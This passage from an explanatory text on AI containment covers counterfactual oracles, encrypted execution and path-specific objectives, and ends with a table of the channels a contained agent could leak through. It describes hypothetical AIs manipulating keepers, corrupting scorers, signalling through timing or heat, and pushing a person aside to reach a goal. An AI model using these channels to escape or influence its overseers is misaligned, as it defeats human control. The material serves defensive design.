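An ordinary oracle is scored on what happens after people read its answer, so it does best by finding a self-fulfilling prediction. Here that prediction is 10.5, the solution to *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*. The counterfactual oracle does best by predicting 6. The table lists the squared error for both answers, where lower is better.

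| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Ordinary oracle's error | Counterfactual oracle's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way, its error fell to zero for answers that nobody read, but not for published answers, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram, the real world's response does not affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that response.

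This protection depends on the automated scorer, which receives the answer directly. If an answer could corrupt the scorer, the oracle would have an incentive to write it. The firm also must not put the same question to another oracle after erasing an answer. The first oracle could anticipate that people would read the second one's answer, and would then again predict a world in which people read an answer. With erasures on 1% of questions, the firm permanently loses one answer in 100. The oracle learns only from those erasures, so 10,000 questions give it 100 training examples.

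A prediction for a world without readers can become wrong once somebody reads it, which is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle predicts that a supplier will miss 12 deliveries, the manager can avoid the problem by moving the orders elsewhere. The paper also proposes a version where erasures happen only inside the model that the AI uses for planning, so the firm would not have to give up real answers. That version depends on the planning model being accurate about a situation that never occurs.

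The design is much less useful for advice. The manager can't ask "what will happen if I follow your recommendation?", because nobody receives a recommendation in the world the oracle predicts. The automated system also needs a measurable outcome. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Readers also still respond to the answer. The oracle had no reason to slant its prediction, but the prediction still raised the company's profit from 6 to 7.8.

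### Running the AI on encrypted data

None of these designs closes physical channels, such as heat and timing, except by building walls. Christiano proposed closing them with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

A simple example shows how a computer can add numbers it cannot see. Someone hides 3 and 5 by adding a secret number to each and keeping only the last two digits of every result. With the secrets 40 and 71, the hidden numbers are 43 and 76. A computer that knows neither secret adds them and gets 119, which becomes 19. Someone who knows the secrets adds them to get 111, which becomes 11, and subtracts that from 19 to get 8, the sum of 3 and 5. This method can only add, but fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply, and adding and multiplying bits is enough to run any program. Craig Gentry showed how to do this in 2009, assuming that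 a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard for any computer to solve efficiently.

Christiano would use it to contain an AI as follows:

1. People encrypt the AI's code and all the data it needs, and keep the secret key far from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted program for a fixed number of steps. It never has the AI's thoughts or its answer in readable form.
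3. The machine deletes the AI and runs a test on the encrypted answer.
4. Someone with the key decrypts a single bit, which shows whether the answer passed.
5. If it passed, people decrypt the result they asked for. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

If the encryption is secure, no practical measurement of heat, power, sound or radio waves can reveal what the AI is computing. The machine performs the same operations whether it is running a dangerous AI or a harmless program of the same length. Only the encrypted numbers differ, and without the key they look random. If the server became hotter whenever the AI was plotting something, a thermometer could distinguish one encrypted program from another, and somebody could use it to break the encryption. The same argument covers physical effects that nobody has listed, whereas shielding and time protection offer no such guarantee.

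Like constant-time code, an encrypted agent must not finish early on easy problems, so every run has to take as long as the hardest case would. The agent also can't browse the web or place an order while it runs, because each request would have to leave in readable form. People have to supply everything it needs in advance.

The answer can still contain anything the test doesn't rule out. If the problem has several valid solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing one, as Christiano acknowledges. Encryption also doesn't make a memo any less persuasive once people decrypt and read it. Christiano originally wanted the AI to deliver a new AI that an automatic test could certify as friendly to people. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people could learn to certify the work of a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano replied that the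 AI could supply the proof and a computer would only have to check it, but he agreed that the weak point was the test, not the encryption.

Estimates in 2026 still put encrypted computation at about 1,000 to 1 million times slower than ordinary computation. Without special hardware, a computer can take about a millisecond to process one encrypted logic gate, while an unencrypted processor completes a whole instruction in a few nanoseconds. If the purchasing agent needs ten seconds of computing to write a memo, the encrypted version would take almost three hours at the low estimate and 116 days at the high one. Special chips would help, but even a tenfold slowdown would multiply the computing bill by ten.

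The security also depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI systems are becoming good at finding weaknesses in such assumptions. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither attack breaks homomorphic encryption, but a contained AI that was better at cryptanalysis than the people containing it might find a flaw they had missed.

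Secure multi-party computation can avoid those assumptions. It splits every number into shares and gives one share to each of three computers. Any single share is random, but two together reveal the number. The computers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by exchanging messages. A small demonstration with a grid simulation took only about three times as long as the unprotected version. A large language model would probably slow down much more, because the computers have to communicate at every multiplication. The firm would also have to be sure that nobody could read the signals from two of the computers at once.

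For most firms, separate hardware and ordinary shielding are a better choice than encrypted execution. An agent that can send email has little need to signal through heat, and encryption would not close the email channel. Encrypted execution makes sense only for a system so dangerous that people are willing to wait months for one checked answer.

### Removing the incentive to use an open channel

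A purchasing agent cannot be useful without influencing the manager. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) leave such channels open and change what the agent gains from them. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate manipulation could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

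Their method first draws a diagram of how an agent's action leads to its reward. If the agent can raise its reward by changing the delicate part, the diagram contains a path from the action through that part to the reward. The designers then calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In simplified notation,

Score(a) = expected reward if the agent does *a* but the delicate part develops as it would under the default.

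No path through the delicate part now leads from the action to the score, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With the new objective, the designers compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

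Suppose the purchasing agent's firm rewards signed contracts and treats the manager's trust in a supplier as delicate. With a plain memo, the manager signs 50% of the time. A flattering memo raises this to 80% entirely by increasing trust, while negotiating a lower price raises it to 65% even if trust stays the same. An ordinary agent writes the flattering memo. Under the path-specific objective, that memo still scores 50% and negotiation scores 65%, so the agent negotiates.

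An honest warning also works by changing what the manager believes. If all the manager's beliefs count as delicate, the agent gains nothing by reporting a supplier's late deliveries. The designers would have to separate the manager's trust, which the agent should not try to change, from the manager's knowledge, which it should. This distinction is close to the one between manipulation and rational persuasion, which monitors also struggle to draw.

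Removing the incentive does not prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. The interests drifted less than with ordinary training, accuracy was barely lower, and training took less than 15% longer. But the interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because drift is built into the simulation.

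The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is very difficult to prove. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences, but they say it could fail if the articles that interest a reader most happen to be the ones that radicalise them. An impact penalty would discourage such a change if the agent could foresee it, but a path-specific objective would not.

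The designers also need a causal diagram of the situation and a good estimate of what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot generally establish the necessary effects beyond a single step. An accurate simulation can establish them, but none exists for a manager.

### The price of closing each channel

Chalmers's argument still holds in part, because every one of these designs sends something useful to a person, so none of them is leakproof in his sense. Fixed lists and proof checkers limit what the leak can contain. The sealed room, the counterfactual oracle and path-specific objectives are meant to remove the AI's reason to get out, which Chalmers assumes a superintelligence would have. If they succeed, the AI may be able to persuade its keepers but would gain nothing by trying.

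Only the limits on content and physical signals are mediation in Anderson's sense, because they hold regardless of what the agent is trying to do. The designs that change incentives depend on the agent pursuing the objective its designers chose. Krueger and colleagues found that a change of training method alone could make programs exploit an effect they had previously ignored, so a firm should not treat a well-designed objective as a substitute for mediation. Such an objective is more useful for channels the firm has to leave open.

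The table lists what it would take to close each of the purchasing agent's channels. Some entries combine measures from earlier sections with the designs described here.

| Channel | Is there a single checkpoint? | What closing it requires | What usefulness is lost | What the firm must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes for the agent's messages, no for what readers do next | Answers from a list the firm wrote, or only a proof checker's verdict | Reasons, unexpected warnings and most advice | Whoever wrote the list or the formal question, and the checker |
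| Hired people | Yes for the agent's own requests and payments, no for the workers' actions | No contact with strangers or hiring sites, and no way to recruit through staff | Errands, phone calls and local checks | Staff who read the agent's output, who could hire someone themselves |
| Hidden messages | Yes, if every output passes through one gate | One permitted form and delivery time for each output, with no free choices left to the agent | Varied wording, urgent messages and the agent's own judgement | The rule for which outputs mean the same thing |
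| Side effects | No, because each thing the agent can change needs its own control | No shared storage, a full reset after each task, and no training on the agent's outputs | Memory, teamwork and learning from past work | The list of things the agent can change, and people's ability to forget its influence |
| Timing | Yes at the network exit, no inside a shared processor | Separate hardware or time protection, plus output at a constant rate | Fast replies and the use of idle computing capacity | The hardware, and the estimate of the longest time a task can take |
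| Physical emissions | No, because each kind of signal needs its own barrier | Shielding and distance for known signals, or encrypted execution | Easy access to the machine, or a slowdown of 1,000 times or more | The list of possible signals, or the encryption and whoever holds the key |
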